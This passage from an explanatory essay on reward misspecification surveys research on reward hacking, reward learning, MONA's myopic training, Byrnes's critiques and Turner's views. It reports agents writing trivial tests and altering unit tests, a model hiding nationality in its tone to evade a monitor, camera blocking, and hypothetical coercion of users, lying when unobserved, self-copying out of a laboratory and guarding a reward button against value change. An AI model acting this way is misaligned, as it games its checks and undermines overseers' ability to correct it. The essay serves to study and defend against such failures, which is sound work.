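Now suppose the agent's proxy reward is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it is 1, a twentieth of M. A full round yields 1 + 20 = 21, or about 0.21 a step, but staying at the instrumental goal yields 1 on every step. So the agent goes there once and never leaves, as if the grant writer polished one application forever and never sent it. The agent's true average reward is then −1, the lowest that any policy can get.

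A reward of 0.2, a hundredth of M, would have the same effect. But the result depends on how rare the opportunity is. With a reward of 1, staying is better only if a round lasts more than 21 steps, which requires ε < 1/19. If ε were 1/15, a round would take 17 steps and average 1.24 reward per step, and the agent would behave as intended.

To state the result generally, Marklund and colleagues define a proxy r̂ as conflating reward and value if, for some positive number c and some constant k,

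c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

Here β is the degree of conflation, which is above 0 and at most 1. The numbers c and k only change the scale and the zero point. There is no discounting in this example, so the value of a state means how much more reward than average the agent can expect from there on. With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, the numbers are:

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Value, counting the common state as 0 |
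|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 1 | 18.6 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 20 | 19.8 |

The instrumental goal is unpleasant, but it is one step from the terminal goal, so its value is nearly as high. Mixing even a little value into the reward therefore makes reaching the instrumental goal much more rewarding. The proxy in the table has a degree of conflation of about 0.10, which is above the threshold of about 0.06 beyond which the agent would be trapped.

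Their Theorem 1 applies to any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If M is large enough and ε is small enough for that degree, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has a true average reward of −1.

The theorem applies only to this example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general one to future work. They do name two conditions that they expect to make other environments sensitive to the same error:

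- Some states offer high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Some states offer high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

Many ordinary jobs seem to meet both. An agent rarely finishes a project, but it can prepare to finish one every day.

### How reward learning produces the error

A designer who knows about this danger might avoid rewarding intermediate steps, but that is harder when the reward is inferred from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and care about health. If an assistant wrongly concludes that this person likes vegetables, it will cook more of them when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream.

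In the usual method of reward learning, people compare two short stretches of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. The algorithm assumes that they choose by the sum of the rewards within each stretch. Sums that are far apart make the choice nearly certain, and equal sums make it a coin flip. In symbols, the probability of choosing A over B is

σ(sum of rewards in A − sum of rewards in B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

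But people also think about what will happen after the clip ends. Suppose they compare two single steps from the same state, one leading to x and the other to y. If they take the future into account, the reward of the shared starting state cancels and they choose x with probability σ(V(x) − V(y)). The algorithm models this probability as σ(r̂(x) − r̂(y)), so it fits the choices perfectly by setting r̂ equal to V.

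This is Theorem 2 of Marklund and colleagues. It assumes unlimited data and comparisons between single steps from a shared state, with enough comparisons to link every pair of states, directly or through a chain of other states. The learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant. More data cannot fix this, because the error comes from the assumption about how people choose.

Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state example. If people judge states by V*, an agent that maximises the learned reward has a true average of −1 for every ε between 0 and 1, provided that

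M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

For ε = 1/100 this means any M above about 1.01. The trip to the terminal goal is only worthwhile if M is more than 1, so the error spoils almost every case where the trip is worthwhile. With longer clips the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value, which Marklund and colleagues also expect to cause severe misalignment.

Some evidence comes from a 2018 study in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, where the key was close, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. It could earn the reward for reaching the goal only once, because that ends the level, but it could keep earning reward by standing on the ladder.

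Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing their hands for one minute, then for gradually longer periods. An AI that learned its reward from professional transcripts could come to value the one-minute exercise for itself. A cured patient would leave and bring no further reward, so the AI would have a reason to repeat the exercise indefinitely. The company could fix this fault once it noticed, but the next intermediate goal might need another fix.

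### When people judge the move instead of the place

Reward learning often works well in practice, which is surprising if it confuses reward with value. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation based on the assumption that people judge how good the agent's decisions were.

Suppose a robot on a grid gets a reward of −1 for each step. In one clip it takes two steps towards its goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The rewards add up to −2 in both clips, but most people would prefer the first. The robot in the second clip has wasted four steps, because it will need two more to get back to where it started. Knox and colleagues call this loss the regret.

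For a single action the regret is the advantage with its sign reversed. The advantage compares an action with the best one available:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Here Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The best action has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative one. The right-hand column of the parcel table lists these advantages. If people choose by regret but the algorithm assumes they choose by summed reward, it will learn an approximation to the advantage and use it as the agent's reward.

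If the approximation is exact, the mistake is harmless, because using A* as the reward amounts to shaping with Φ = V*, which leaves the best policies unchanged. Changing the discount factor doesn't alter them either, because the best possible return from every state under this reward is 0.

The contrast with Marklund and colleagues is smaller than it looks. When two steps start from the same state, choosing by regret and choosing by the value of the next state give the same answer, so both results can start from the same choices. The results differ because the algorithm fits a different function in each case. A function that scores only states, as in the three-state example, has to represent the value, while one that scores actions in states can represent the advantage.

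However, a learned advantage will contain errors, and a constant added to every score is a dangerous one. When the clips are equally long, this constant leaves all the comparisons unchanged, so the data do not determine it. In the grid example, a step away from the goal has an advantage of −2 and the step back has 0. If every score is 1.5 too high, going out and back earns −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, and the robot can repeat this forever to gain more reward. If every score is too low, each extra step lowers the total reward, so the agent hurries to end the task, even if the task was supposed to continue.

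Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid environments with simulated preferences. One agent treated the learned scores as rewards and added them up, while the other took the highest-scoring action each time. The agents performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers had correctly predicted the better agent from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

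When the team shifted the scores so that the best action in each state scored exactly 0, the difference disappeared. They don't recommend this fix in general, because it could change the best policy if people were actually judging by summed reward. A milder fix is to extend the clips past the end of the task, with zero reward for the added steps. This moved the top scores closer to 0 but not all the way.

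Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to chatbots. When developers trained ChatGPT and similar systems on human preferences, they treated each reply as a complete task, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0, even though a conversation has many turns. This choice is hard to justify if the learned scores are rewards, because the benefits of a good reply may come later in the conversation. If the scores are advantages, the system should choose the reply with the highest score, and it doesn't need to add up scores over several turns.

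### An agent that looks only one step ahead

The trouble in all these cases comes from looking ahead twice, first when the judge forecasts the future and again when the agent sums those forecasts over its own future. The designers could reward only how good the present moment is and let the agent do all the forecasting. Or they could leave the forecasting to the judge and train the agent to maximize only its next score.

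The second plan works in the three-state example. An agent at the instrumental goal that compares only the values of its two possible next states finds 18.6 for staying and 19.8 for moving on, so it moves on. The agent that added up these same values got trapped.

Paul Christiano proposed agents of this kind in 2014 and called them approval-directed. At each step, such an agent takes the action that its overseer would rate most highly. A team at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, whose title stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", train the agent to choose, in each state s, the action a that maximises

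r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The agent does not use later rewards to choose an action.

MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, at least two of which are useless on their own. For example, an agent might tamper with a sensor now to collect undeserved reward later. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the later reward reinforces the tampering. Under MONA it doesn't, so the agent learns to tamper only if the overseer approves of the tampering itself. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the plan as a hack, as long as the tampering looks no more useful than the alternatives.

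Farquhar and colleagues prove that the method need not make an agent weak. If the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, the one-step agent is optimal. If it equals the value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state, and can do better than an agent that only imitates the expert, because it picks the best next step assuming the expert will take over afterwards.

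### What the MONA experiments found

The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods received the same rewards in the two settings that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The only difference was whether rewards from the second step could influence what the model learned to do in the first.

In one experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write easy tests. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list already in order, then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. It earned less of the training reward, but its code did better on high-quality tests that the team had held back.

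In the other, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The team built the data so that income and expenses indicated the correct answer 70% of the time, while nationality always did. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

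The ordinary agent scored well above that and hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when they were Welsh. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap made no difference to its score.

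In one run the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still hid the information. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality, so it probably didn't learn to use a code because of the penalty.

The third setting was a grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both for twice the reward. The researchers varied how far ahead the agent looked. The one-step agent behaved as intended, and agents that looked further ahead increasingly learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise they found a horizon at which it did well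 without blocking the camera.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took figures for this grid from DeepMind's released data. With a neural network as the agent, ordinary training ended in reward hacking 91.5% of the time and in the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. For MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. These percentages confirm the original experiment's findings but do not come from a new run of it.

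### How good the judge has to be

The approval in that experiment was ideal, because the researchers computed it from a policy that already did the task correctly. Heath tried a more realistic version in which the approval came from two simple classifiers, one trained to predict the intended behaviour and the other to predict hacking. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

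Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. Heath points out that an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The low success rate may also be due more to the short training than to the classifiers.

The problem returns if an overseer tries to improve the forecasts by checking what really happens after each action. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the monitor's score with the result of letting an untrained copy of the model finish the task from the agent's summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the tone led the copy to a better decision, which raised the score.

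Even a very good forecaster can lead an overseer to reward a trick without understanding it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market on how well each loan decision will score. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly bet on a high score, and the overseer would then reward the trick. For MONA to work, approval has to depend on whether the overseer can see why an action would help.

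Even with a good overseer, MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The agent can also still earn more reward by making its current action look better than it is. Designers therefore have to divide the work into steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and nobody knows how small those would have to be for a very capable agent. MONA doesn't rule out longer hacks either, because the first step of one may happen to look best for other reasons.

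The biggest drawback is that the agent learns only long-term plans whose steps make sense to its judge. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because no human judge would have approved of it beforehand.

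In Go that would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward may be faulty, a baffling move could be a discovery or a way of exploiting the fault, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because people could probably still notice and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They developed it for agents whose plans people can no longer check.

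## What goes wrong when reward depends on what can be observed?

MONA limits an agent to plans that its overseer can follow. Rewarding what happens, instead of what a judge expects to happen, is one way past that limit. This works in Go, but few other aims are as easy to check as winning a game. Usually the reward has to depend on a stand-in, such as a measurement or people's reactions, and a capable agent may find ways to produce the stand-in without the thing it stands for.

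### Rewarding smiles

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison suggested giving machines "unconditional love for all humans" as their main innate emotion. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then use this learned recognition to reward more intelligent machines, positively when people are happy and negatively when they are unhappy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, later opened *Magical Categories*, an essay about how such a proposal could go wrong, with this passage.

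He had already objected on a mailing list in 2003 that a drug that made everyone euphoric would satisfy such a reward, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The system would seem to work as long as the AI was unable to replace people with mannequins, or expected to lose if it tried. Hibbard (2003) answered that the essence of intelligence is a simulation model of the world that predicts long-term effects.

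A 2008 book chapter, which *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes, replaced the mannequins with tiny pictures of smiley faces covering the galaxy. Hibbard had seen a draft of the chapter and complained in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that Yudkowsky was confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one primitive kind of neural network. Yudkowsky (2006) replied that the problem applied to supervised learning and reinforcement in general. Hibbard (2006) countered that Yudkowsky had given specific examples without demonstrating a general problem.

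Hibbard was right that a more intelligent machine would not mistake a molecular picture for a face. But whether the picture counts as happiness depends on the training examples, which contain no molecular pictures. In the 2001 plan, the designers also finalise the recogniser before they build the more intelligent machine, so that machine could know the recogniser was wrong and collect the reward anyway. A later version of the plan added a second layer, in which people's agreement would reinforce the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could satisfy this layer too, by making tiny speakers that say "Yes! Good job!"

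Hibbard himself changed his view. He published a note called *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), and in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) he discussed machines that corrupt the source of their reward. As a remedy, he proposed judging outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another. For instance, people's current values could be used to judge a future in which the machine may have changed what people want.

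### Measured results, corrected by the user

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton object to human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences, because an agent trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from the environment. For example, an expert who rates a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging it, but someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty provides a grounded reward.

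No single measurement suits every task, so they suggest that a neural network could compute the reward. The network would receive the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and would choose and combine signals to suit the user's goal. For "help me learn Spanish", it might return the user's exam results. For "improve my fitness", it would use heart rate, sleep and steps, which in the simplest case could mean

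r = w₁ × (fall in resting heart rate) + w₂ × (hours of sleep) + w₃ × (steps taken)

The user's satisfaction then adjusts the network, or in this simple case the weights. If the user is exhausted and says so, w₃ might fall. Learning thus happens at two levels, with the agent maximising r and a slower process changing r to increase the user's satisfaction. The plan needs little human effort because the instruments supply a reward all day and the user only has to comment occasionally.

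Silver and Sutton think this could make agents safer. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole planet. Silver and Sutton suggest that signs of human concern could change the reward long before that, much as people revise the goals they set for each other when they see someone exploiting a loophole. They acknowledge that this offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Silver also said on a podcast that he did not claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research.

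### How an agent could exploit the signals

Byrnes's *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) agrees that powerful agents will probably learn from experience, but argues that this plan for steering them would fail. His first objection is that an agent can get good measurements in ways the user wouldn't want. If a wearable tracker counts steps, the agent can attach it to a paint shaker. It can drug the user to lengthen their sleep, or force them to exercise and stop them from turning the agent off. If the reward depends on a Spanish exam in five years, the agent can bribe or threaten the examiner.

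The agent could also steal money to pay for excellent tutors. The user may then really learn Spanish, and the exam may measure that accurately, but the reward leaves out everything else, including the theft. A better exam would therefore stop the bribery but not the stealing.

The user's feedback is meant to catch such behaviour. But Byrnes argues that if feedback is part of the reward, the agent can force people to give good reports, or change people so that they show more happiness and less distress. Yudkowsky made the same objection to Hibbard, about smiles rather than satisfaction scores.

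In the two-level version, feedback only selects the reward. Byrnes imagines two buttons on a wall, "good" and "bad", which adjust the weights on a hundred signals. He calls the possible weightings "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every weighting would lead a sufficiently capable agent to do something terrible, a clever way of choosing between them doesn't help. Byrnes says Silver and Sutton's description is vague and admits he may have misunderstood it. He also supports his premise that every weighting is dangerous with examples but doesn't prove it.

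### When correction comes too late

Designers already correct rewards by trial and error, and can switch off an agent that misbehaves. When the boat in the racing game went round in circles, for example, they could have added rewards for passing points along the course. Byrnes expects this procedure to keep working, and to keep making money, until agents become good enough at planning to take it into account. An agent that expects its programmers to interfere can plan around them, just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed brings a packed lunch. It might behave well until they can no longer interfere.

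An agent that never stops learning would still correct most of its mistakes after trying a bad plan, but that is too late for an action that nobody can undo, such as copying itself out of the laboratory. In the comments on the post, Byrnes adds that the agent also wouldn't correct mistakes about situations it deliberately avoids. For example, a person who avoids a drug for fear of addiction never gets the reward that would change their mind. That is good for the person, but designers could similarly struggle to change an agent that avoids the experiences they want it to learn from.

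### Punishing lies and punishing detected lies

Correction also depends on somebody noticing the fault. Suppose a successful lie earns an agent 1 and detection costs it 10. If the chance of detection is p, the expected reward for lying is

1 − 10p

so lying pays whenever p is below 10%. Now suppose overseers check 90% of the agent's statements, catch every lie among them, and catch none of the others. An agent that can't tell which statements they will check loses an average of 8 per lie and learns to be honest. A more perceptive agent learns to lie only when nobody is checking, and earns 1 each time. Raising the penalty to 1,000 makes no difference to this agent, because it never pays the penalty. The reward function is the same for both agents, and the better one learns the worse lesson.

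Byrnes's *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) applies this argument to every reward that depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. Such a reward consistently favours not getting caught, but it favours following the rules only when breaking them would be detected. Byrnes therefore expects the agent to end up motivated to avoid getting caught. Hibbard had made a similar point about a company's AI instructed to maximise profits. It would avoid crimes because legal trouble lowers profits, and would commit them if it found a way to avoid the legal trouble.

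Byrnes goes further and predicts that such an agent would send out a copy of itself to gather money and power if it were sure of getting away with it, because an ally outside the laboratory could help with almost anything the reward measures. He concedes that this argument "isn't airtight", since it shows only that the strategy would increase the agent's reward, and training often fails to find strategies that would do so.

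One objection he considers is that an agent might learn "follow the rules" because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". But learning algorithms can already learn exceptions that affect reward. For example, an agent playing *Pac-Man* can learn to avoid ghosts except when they turn blue.

Another idea is to set traps in which the agent seems to be unobserved but isn't, and to punish it when it misbehaves. Byrnes compares this with punishing a prisoner for trying to escape. After several failed attempts, the prisoner will be more careful, but he will still leave if a riot kills the guards and opens the gates. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished him, while training helps to form what the agent wants. Still, if the agent has already been rewarded for some lies, a trap may only teach it to recognise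 traps.

Better overseers are a more promising answer. Paul Christiano has expressed hope for a reward function that becomes smarter along with the agent. A reader commenting on Byrnes's post described how people might achieve this by starting with an honest human and using each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next. Byrnes accepted this as a valid counterargument and revised the post, although he doubts the approach for other reasons. In the revised version, he accepts that such assistants might stop an agent from drifting very far towards deception, but maintains that they would still miss some misconduct. Another reader pointed out that a reward that responds to the agent's thoughts would have the same weakness if the agent could fake the inner signs of sincerity.

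### Would developers have to solve this anyway?

One reader of Byrnes's criticism of Silver and Sutton argued that a faulty reward would hold back an agent's abilities as well as its honesty. A company that rewarded AI researchers for impressive papers would get papers that looked good but didn't work. Progress would stall until someone found a better reward, which might also help make agents safe.

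Byrnes replied that the company could delay the reward. It might ask an agent to earn a billion dollars, then press a reward button only once the money was in the bank and verification was complete. People can judge a result without knowing how to produce it, just as they can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. This approach would require agents that can learn from rare rewards, but he thinks any general agent will need that ability. So a company could make a lot of money from an agent that would seize the button if it could.

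The reader objected that automation loses most of its value if people have to grade the work. The reader also found Byrnes's example hopeful, because if a highly capable agent could have taken the button during a whole year and didn't, that would be good evidence about its motives. Byrnes agreed, but said he had been imagining an agent that couldn't take it. He also conceded that the button would not work for research on AI safety, because experts can find a wrong argument convincing. They therefore disagree mostly about how much valuable work people can check after it is finished.

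Another reader suggested that an agent would be too weak to force anyone to give good feedback while its values were forming. Any early attempt would earn disapproval, so it would learn not to coerce people. Byrnes replied that a chess program may learn early that losing its queen is bad and later discover when to sacrifice it. That is true of a program that keeps experimenting, but an agent that had come to dislike coercion might never try it. Byrnes counts such deliberate avoidance as one of the exceptions to the rule that mistakes correct themselves.

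A third reader defended Silver by arguing that this is a normal engineering problem, and that researchers will have time to solve it while agents are still too weak to do irreparable harm. That argument depends on whether the important faults appear in weak agents. The lying example shows how a fault could stay hidden until an agent became more perceptive.

### Why almost every proxy can mislead

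Researchers have also tried to establish in general when a stand-in is safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which expresses the designers' aim, with a proxy. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

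J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if an agent could raise its proxy score by switching to a policy with a lower true score. If no two policies allow this, the proxy and true rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The numbers in the table are the rewards for each room, in that order.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? |
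|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

These answers assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, even the first proxy fails. The proxy gives 0.5 to a robot that cleans the attic half the time and 0 to one that always cleans the kitchen, but their true rewards are 0.5 and 1.

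Skalse and colleagues prove that a pair of rewards is almost always hackable, meaning that some change of policy increases one reward's return and reduces the other's. If a set of policies includes some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its probabilities, two rewards are unhackable on that set only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy collects it. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change to the policy's probabilities shifts the weights so that one sum increases and the other decreases.

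It doesn't help to consider only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or policies that are nearly free of randomness, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction. The shaping rewards of Ng and colleagues avoid the problem because they don't change the ranking of policies.

Skalse and colleagues show that when the list of policies is finite, some useful, unhackable proxy always exists. Their proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies tie, before any pair reverses its ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition the proof needed, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line.

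The same paper extends the idea to agents that plan with a world model, a learned simulation of what their actions will do. Silver and Sutton want their agents to plan this way. Even with a perfect reward, an error in the simulation can make a worse policy look better. Such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and here limiting the agent to a finite list of policies does not, in general, guarantee that it avoids them. The paper does identify a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid reversals above a chosen size.

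These results support Byrnes's suspicion that no mixture of signals is completely safe, but they don't show that every mixture is disastrous. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true ranking of just two policies, even if the reversal is tiny and no agent would ever learn either policy. For example, the reward for clean dishes is hackable if a dishwashing robot has some policy that neglects the dishes and solves climate change, but that gives us little reason to worry about the robot. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest ignoring small reversals or weighting each by how likely training is to encounter it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, the best one under the learned reward and a reference policy. This guarantee is much weaker, but designers have some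 chance of obtaining it.

### How much information a safe reward needs

Hackability concerns only whether a proxy can mislead. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when maximising a proxy leads to disaster. They consider an agent that understands its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy scores only outcomes, and the designers finalise it before the agent learns about the environment.

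Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two cases. In the first, a policy is chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the aim, so it does little good but also little harm. For example, a humanoid robot with random settings falls over and lies there. In the second, a superintelligent robot maximises a random reward function. This is much worse, because the robot may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The average true reward is therefore well above zero in the first case and close to zero in the second. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold V between these two averages and call anything below it catastrophic.

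Their main theorem gives the least information, I, that the proxy must contain about the true reward for the agent to reach the threshold:

I ≥ (1/p) × D

where

D = V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))

Here ε is a small number equal to the average true reward the agent would get if it were given an unrelated reward, plus half the standard deviation. D grows as ε shrinks, roughly because safe outcomes become rarer and take more information to identify. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances. If p is one in a million, the designers need something like a list of a million safe outcomes before the agent can expect to find one it can reach.

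Suppose V is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and p is one in a million. Then D is about 4 bits, and the proxy needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Many photographs are larger than that, so the theorem alone doesn't make a safe reward impractical. But Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that maintains a company's software, where an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and test logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on these rough judgements.

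The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. A second theorem covers an agent that generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little if similar outcomes are about equally easy to reach. They leave other kinds of generalisation for later work, and these could matter a great deal, because people's preferences carry over between very different situations.

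In their example of a catastrophe, a software agent manages an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing safety tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns that begin when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The measured results improve until a much larger blackout occurs. Designers could fix this fault once they knew about it, but they can't list every such fault in advance.

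One way to avoid this problem is to limit how hard the agent pursues the proxy. A third theorem shows that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can do better than no information if the agent stays close enough to a harmless starting policy. The other way, proposed by Silver and Sutton, is to keep updating the reward as the agent acts. The theorems don't cover this case, so Silver and Sutton's plan depends on whether people can notice and correct faults in time.

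### What developers reward language models for

Developers of language models already use several kinds of reward, often in combination:

- Automatic checks. A program tests whether an answer is correct, whether code passes its tests or whether a proof is valid. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.
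- Learned preference models. A network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers supplies the reward.
- Written principles. Developers write a list of principles, sometimes called a constitution, and another model judges how well each answer follows it.

A proof checker is hard to fool because it tests directly for a valid proof, though it doesn't test whether the theorem was worth proving. Unit tests cover only some of the ways a program can fail. Preference models and judges that apply principles score what the model wrote, and can reward a false statement that looks true. The argument about undetected lies therefore applies to all of these, but to very different degrees.

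Byrnes gives two reasons why training on human preferences has not produced the scheming he fears. Language models get most of their abilities from predicting text, before they receive any reward, and developers usually reward each answer separately, as MONA does with each step. Developers also keep the model close to its original behaviour, the kind of limit that Marklund and colleagues recommend. Without this limit, a model may learn to print nonsense such as "bean bean bean" because the preference network scores it highly. Byrnes is more worried about training with automatic checks, because models trained this way have often lied and cheated, and because developers may come to rely on it for longer tasks.

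How often reward hacking occurs depends heavily on the test. Skalse and colleagues report that in 2022 Alexander Pan's team built faulty proxies for nine settings, and that training led to hacking in five. In the camera grid from the MONA experiments, ordinary training nearly always led to hacking. Neither result estimates how often language models hack rewards in everyday use. For software tasks, Marklund and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini as evidence that agents modify unit tests to improve their scores.

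Any such rate includes only the hacks that somebody detects. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks and its developers catch 80% of the cases, so they measure a rate of 8%. They then train the model against the cheating they caught, after which it cheats on 5% of tasks and they catch only 20% of the cases. The measured rate has fallen from 8% to 1%, but the true rate has only halved. Byrnes expects developers to train away early warning signs in much the same way and think they have solved the problem.

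## Will the agent come to value what it was rewarded for?

Even if the designers find a reward that is right in every case, the agent can still learn the wrong values, like the cleaning robot that threw out a child's toys. Each reward changes the agent only slightly, and what it ends up pursuing depends on the combined effect of those changes.

### What a reward does to an agent

Many agents learn by policy gradients, a family of methods that adjust the policy directly. After the agent takes action a in state s, the simplest of these methods changes the policy's parameters, θ, as follows:

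θ ← θ + αG × ∇log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action, G is the return that followed and α is the learning rate. The last term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action more likely. Suppose a robot next to a piece of litter is equally likely to pick it up or walk past. It picks up the litter and earns a reward of 1. If the policy has a single parameter and α is 1, the chance that the robot picks up litter next time rises from 50% to about 62%. The return is only a multiplier that determines how strongly the update favours the action, and the rule doesn't require the policy to represent reward.

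Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, concludes from this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training with reward does not generally produce a reward optimiser. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Such an agent would rather have the reward of eating pizza without any pizza than eat pizza without the reward. But most people who eat pizza with friends are thinking about the friends or the way to the restaurant. When the taste triggers a reward, the brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, and few of these are about reward, so the person comes to like pizza and company.

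Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Eventually the robot may work out that the button changes its behaviour and that it could press the button itself. But its training has strengthened habits of noticing rubbish and putting it away. If it cares about putting rubbish away, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead. Turner quotes a caveat from Quintin Pope, whose conversations with him led to the essay, that the robot would probably still want control of the button, to stop anyone else from changing its values.

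Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot's target is the only red object in its training world, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet few people make fitness their main goal.

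Turner originally claimed that policy gradients reinforce whatever computations came before the reward. This is not true in general, and he has since revised the essay to claim only that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The weaker claim is enough for his main point, since many different goals would lead to the same actions in those situations.

### When an agent does pursue reward

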